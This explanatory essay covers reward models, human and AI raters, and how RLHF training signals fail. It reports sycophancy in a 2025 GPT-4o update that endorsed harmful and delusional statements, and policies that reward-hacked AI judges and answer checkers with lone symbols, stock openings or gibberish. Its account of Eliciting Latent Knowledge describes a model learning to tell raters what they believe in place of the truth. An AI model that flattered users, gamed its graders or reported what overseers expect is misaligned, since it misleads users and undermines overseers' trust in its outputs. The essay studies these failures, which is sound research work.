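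In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to flattering AI in two experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated those answers as higher in quality and trusted the flattering system more, so training a system on such ratings would reward flattery.

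OpenAI did something similar on a large scale in 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25 and withdrew it four days later, after the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

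OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of the users' positive reactions.

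The thumbs ratings and the A/B tests both depended on how much users liked an answer soon after reading it. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence of quality, and the testers' dissent deserved more weight than it got. It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI says they likely played a role, but its account doesn't compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

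### AI raters agree more than people do

People typically agree on about three quarters of pairwise comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 73% of the time, and raters who had not taken it agreed 77% of the time.

AI raters often agree with one another more than human raters do. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six AI models compared pairs of Chinese-language answers to 300 prompts. Any two students agreed on 77–80% of the pairs, and any two models on 90–96%. A student and a model agreed on an average of 83%, so the students agreed slightly more with the models than with one another.

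Spearman's correction adjusts the agreement between two groups for disagreement within each. If two raters would match by chance half the time, agreement beyond chance averages 0.57 among the students, 0.85 among the models and 0.66 between the groups. The corrected value is 0.66 / √(0.57 × 0.85), or roughly 0.95. The two groups therefore had nearly the same preferences overall, and the main difference was that the models varied less from one another. The estimate is rough, partly because students could declare ties. It also can't show whether the preferences were right, because the comparison had no outside standard.

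When researchers do have an answer key, AI raters turn out to make many of the same mistakes. The nine judges that amounted to about two independent ones come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Its formula for the effective number of judges is

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18.

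The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was only 0.55, below even the lenient threshold. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Judges can therefore share mistakes without strong overall agreement. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. With independent judges who had the same individual error patterns, it would have been about 94% accurate.

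Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. It was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

The same paper estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. This comparison favors people because the answer key is the crowd's majority view, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. The finding about AI judges doesn't depend on that key, since their effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a fixed key.

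### Better judges with more similar errors

More accurate judges can have more closely correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench. The panels included open-weight models, which anybody can download, and frontier models, which were among the most capable available.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
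|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges had the lowest effective number but the highest accuracy, so the effective number is a poor guide to which panel to use. In the invented example of two rater pools, single raters were about equally accurate, so shared error decided which pool was better. Here, differences in accuracy between the judges mattered more than shared error.

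On a collection about safety, however, majority voting did not make the same three judges more accurate. A single judge was right 71% of the time on average, but the judges' errors correlated at 0.60, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the frontier judges' high correlation. When the key is wrong on an item, all the judges who answer correctly are marked wrong together. If judges made independent errors on 5% of items and 3% of the key were wrong, their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.33. The paper tested for this by randomly flipping up to 10% of the key, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But it ran that test on the open-weight judges, which already make so many errors that a few more from the key have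 little effect on the correlation.

Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. The paper reports repeated draws of 100 pairs of answers, with ten open-weight judges voting on each pair. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

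Some shared weaknesses are easy for a system to find during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which AI judges approved answers that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening. The average false positive rate on these answers was 81% for one Llama model, 67% for a Qwen model, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. When the researchers trained a system with a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the system had learned that the judge would accept an empty answer.

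### Why a capable learner might predict the raters

In these cases, the raters missed something they could have found with more time or better instructions. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu consider a harder case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and understands events there better than its developers do. The developers train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place, and grade its answers using camera footage. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place.

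The system could learn to report what it knows about the diamond. It could also learn to report what a person watching the footage would believe. The argument that training favours the person's belief runs as follows:

1. Training rewards answers that match the raters' judgements, whether or not those judgements are true.
2. Raters make some of their mistakes in predictable circumstances, such as when a screen blocks the camera.
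3. A capable learner can work out what raters will believe in those circumstances.
4. A learner that gives the raters' answer then scores higher than one that gives the true answer.
5. Training favours whatever scores higher.

Suppose a screen fools the raters on 5% of the training questions. A system that answers truthfully matches 95% of the ratings, while one that predicts what the raters believe matches all of them. If the raters make random slips on 5% of the questions instead, both systems match 95%, because no learner can predict a random slip. The argument therefore applies to consistent errors, and it gets stronger the more reliably raters make them.

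Removing every mistaken rating from the training data would take away the advantage that predicting the raters has over telling the truth, but both strategies would then fit the data perfectly. Training on those ratings would not favour the truth, and the two strategies would give different answers only later, on questions that people get wrong.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so they only need to show that this failure is possible. As a prediction about actual systems, the argument is weakest in its third and fifth steps. Modelling a person's beliefs about the diamond may be harder than reporting where the diamond is, especially for a system that already represents the facts. Training also doesn't always find the strategy with the highest score.

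### What strong students copy from weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a capable model copies a weaker one's mistakes. They trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then trained a larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

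gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that copied every mistake the supervisor made would recover none of it.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an extra training term rewarded it for trusting its own confident predictions. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, though one would expect them to copy more if greater capability always made a learner better at predicting its supervisor's mistakes.

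The results were much worse on the task closest to rating chatbot answers. When the larger model learned to predict people's preferences from a weak model's labels, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's errors, because large models are trained on huge amounts of human writing and so learn the kinds of mistakes people make.

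In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that students gained more from weak supervisors when each knew things the other didn't. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, AI raters may increasingly make the errors that their students are already inclined to make. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys likewise contained mistakes that the model already tended to produce.

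These weak-to-strong experiments train the student on a fixed set of labels, so they don't show what happens when a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers. This matters in practice because a reward model could avoid learning most of its raters' mistakes but still reproduce a few, and the chatbot could find answers that those mistakes reward.

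## Whether a more accurate reward trains a better system

Choosing raters for their agreement helps only if a more accurate reward also trains a better system. Accuracy must matter at the extremes, because a system can't learn quality from a reward unrelated to it. But developers usually choose among reward models that are all moderately accurate, and the most accurate of those often doesn't produce the best system.

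### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a reward model gives the better output the higher score. Random scores would give an accuracy of about 50%.

The measure became standard largely because it is practical. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that computing it requires knowing only which output people preferred, not the true reward. Developers also don't have to train a system with every candidate reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call such full training runs the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. They compared 12 cheaper measures with the results of a training experiment in which people judged the trained systems on a public platform.

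Mistakes in the test labels distort ranking accuracy, just as they distorted the scores in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. Random mistakes make a reward model look worse than it is, so a perfect one scores 80% if 20% of the labels are wrong. Errors that the test labels share with the training ratings make a reward model look better than it is.

### Two rewards with the same ranking

Even with perfect labels, ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows:

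| | Good answer | Fair answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's starting probability | 20% | 80% | One in a million |
| Wide reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Narrow reward | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

Both rewards order every pair correctly and range from −1 to 1. But most of the narrow reward's range lies between the other answers and one that the policy almost never gives. This lowers its reward variance, the average squared distance between the reward and its mean over the policy's own outputs. The variance is 0.16 for the wide reward and 0.0016 for the narrow one.

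In a simple model of training, each answer has its own adjustable weight, which determines its probability. Each step changes that weight in proportion to

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

The push on the good answer is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the wide reward and 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 with the narrow one. At a learning rate of 0.1, the policy takes about 100 steps to reach giving the good answer 90% of the time with the wide reward and about 1,000 with the narrow one.

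A KL penalty makes this delay a permanent loss, as it does with random errors. Under a penalty where the good answer's share rises to 83% with the wide reward, it reaches only 25% with the narrow reward.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* With everything else equal, the minimum time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of −1/3. A hundredfold drop in variance therefore multiplies the minimum by at least 4.6, and in the example the actual time rose tenfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can train a system arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks nearly every pair of outputs in the wrong order can train it quickly if it singles out one good output. The best reward also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example wrote nonsense half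 the time, the narrow reward would quickly train it to stop writing nonsense.

Rescaling the rewards enlarges their noise along with the signal. GRPO already divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers. Without noise, this makes the wide and narrow rewards identical in a group of good and fair answers, but real reward models are noisy. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects every score, it accounts for about 6% of the variance in the wide reward and 86% in the narrow one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the smallest possible error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a learned reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

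### When the true reward was not the fastest teacher

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, so they could compute accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from an existing collection. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order.

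| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the collection's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the unsqueezed true reward did worse than one of the learned rewards. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

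The negative correlation depends on the squeezed reward, which would only be built to make this point, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs had a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those models which of the two mattered. The choice of test outputs does matter, because the model that scored best on the collection scored worst on the policy's own outputs.

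Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the less accurate rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Policies trained on accurate rewards usually changed less to reach a given quality.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. The least accurate reward model had the highest reward variance for every language model, and its scores rose the most during training, but it did not produce the best systems. The best reward model differed from one language model to another.

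### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but Shang and colleagues use the formula for the policy's update to show that reward errors can be harmful, harmless or even helpful, depending on what the policy tends to write.

An error in the reward is usually harmless if the output still scores below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 0, and an answer that should get −0.3 gets −0.9. It may now rank below an answer that should get −0.5, which lowers ranking accuracy, but training still makes both answers rarer.

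Errors on very improbable outputs hardly matter either, since the push is proportional to the output's probability. If a one-in-a-million answer gets a reward of 1 instead of −1, the push on it is at most about two millionths. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error barely changes the trained policy, even if every update includes all possible outputs. The guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and for it to hold over longer training, the outputs must be exponentially rarer.

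This is less reassuring for a chatbot than it sounds. Although any particular long answer is improbable, the effect of an error depends on the combined probability of all the answers that share it. In the arithmetic experiments, an error tied to a single phrase could affect a tenth of the outputs, and it was ruinous if the phrase had a negative conditional advantage.

### Why underrating a decent answer can help

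An error in the reward can speed up learning if it stops the policy from converging on an answer that is only decent. The next example uses the rewards from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, with invented starting probabilities.

| | Best answer | Decent answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Push with the true reward | +0.014 | +0.372 | −0.386 |
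| Flawed reward | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Push with the flawed reward | +0.020 | −0.006 | −0.014 |

With the true reward, the push on the decent answer is 26 times as strong as the push on the best one, because the policy gives the decent answer more often. By the time the policy gives the decent answer 98% of the time, the best answer's share has fallen to about 0.3%. The average reward has also risen to nearly 0.8, so the push on the best answer is about 20 times weaker than at the start. With the flawed reward, which underrates the decent answer, the best answer gains from the first step. Shang and colleagues prove that, with the true reward, the delay before the best answer gains can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough.

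The proof assumes exact updates, but real training uses only a sample of answers. If the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, that answer appears in about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups, the flawed reward gives every answer the same score, so the policy learns nothing. Shang and colleagues found similar trends in simulations with sampled updates, but they also cite work in which a policy that almost never succeeded did better when training began with partial credit.

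One experiment tested the idea by training a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. An instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model started out much better at one instruction, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both instructions and the strict reward failed.

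Shang and colleagues then tried to build a better test of reward models. Their measure, harm-aware accuracy, doesn't penalize a misordered comparison if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using a strong reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to outputs the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

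With only 13 reward models, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The experiment shows that the measure is unreliable for choosing among a dozen candidates, but it doesn't establish how strong the underlying relationship is. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings alone carry too little information about the true reward.

### Picking an answer and training a policy

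A reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the results much better when the model is only used to choose among answers. In best-of-*n* selection, the developer keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, as in the example with two pools of raters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt. Their benchmark mostly consists of finding the one correct answer among four. The models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills.

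Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the wide and narrow rewards would pick the same answer from any sample. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for this purpose. The reward also doesn't change what the system writes, so its errors can't spread.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The system's average score before training was 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker systems, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the system's average to around 60 if they suited the policy. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may have hidden differences that appeared later in training.

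The match between reward model and policy mattered more. Performance dropped sharply when the two were built on different starting models, even closely related ones, or trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed this way. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own system instead of using the finished reward model.

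### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so the reasons can be checked as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. But when each was used to train the same smaller model, the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising.

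Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that rewards bullet points can do well on a benchmark where good answers tend to have them, but it becomes less accurate on a policy's answers once the policy learns to add bullet points to bad ones.

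Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the trained systems' later performance. A score that counted a verdict only if its reasons also matched correlated at 0.95. The results on the other two benchmarks were similar.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six other reward models for which Lai and colleagues list full training results, performance correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and at 0.90 with the stricter score. Six models are too few to show that these correlations differ. The main advantage of the stricter score was that it flagged the one judge that led to a collapse, which is still useful to a developer. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the stricter score partly measures how closely a judge's reasoning matches Gemini's.

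### Checkers that were better on paper

Verifiers can show the same mismatch. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied programs that use fixed rules to compare mathematical answers with an answer key. When these programs accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of their format. The researchers therefore had a small language model review every rejected answer.

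A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests when trained with this more accurate combination, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone. Huang and colleagues then trained the small reviewer to check answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But the model trained with the improved reviewer averaged only 55.6. On another set of problems, using the improved reviewer lowered the result from 58.7 to 55.5.

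After about 450 rounds of training, the system had learned to get a single "{" or a long string of gibberish past the improved reviewer. The fixed set contained only real attempts at the problems, so it couldn't reveal this weakness. The researchers also tried 13 kinds of trick on the reviewers. One kind, an opening phrase designed to mislead, fooled the improved reviewer 35% of the time, up from 22% before its extra training.

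A checker can also be both accurate and hard to trick. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, was more accurate than the improved reviewer on the fixed answers, and the main tricks almost never fooled it. In training, its rewards stayed close to those of GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as the standard. The system trained on those rewards did about as well as any other on a difficult competition.

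### When accuracy does predict improvement

More accurate checking helps most where simple rules fail. On general science questions, where the rules recognized only 47% of right answers, adding a language model to the rules improved the trained system by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker mattered more when answers were harder to verify.

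*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models trained better chatbots. Chatbots trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Reward models with higher benchmark scores were generally better, but a higher benchmark score didn't guarantee a better chatbot, and the reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more.

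Some of the correlations may be weak because the reward models were so similar in accuracy. If accuracy correlates with performance at 0.87 across a wide range of models, the expected correlation drops to about 0.40 among models whose accuracy varies a quarter as much, even though the underlying relationship is the same. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, so a single collapse could outweigh any benefit of higher accuracy.

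Tests that resemble the intended use should predict results better. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted results much better than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants. Its ranking of six reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.14 or less for two older tests. Its correlation with the results of best-of-n selection was only 0.26. But with only six models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, so these results can't establish that the new test predicts better.

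Accuracy therefore matters most on the policy's own outputs, which change during training. A test on the untrained policy's answers would probably have missed the "{", because the policy hadn't yet learned to write it. Huang and colleagues caught the problem by repeating the test at each checkpoint. They drew 1,000 training questions, had the current policy answer them, and compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's. The two stayed close until about round 450, when the checker's rewards rose sharply. GPT-4o's later fell steeply.
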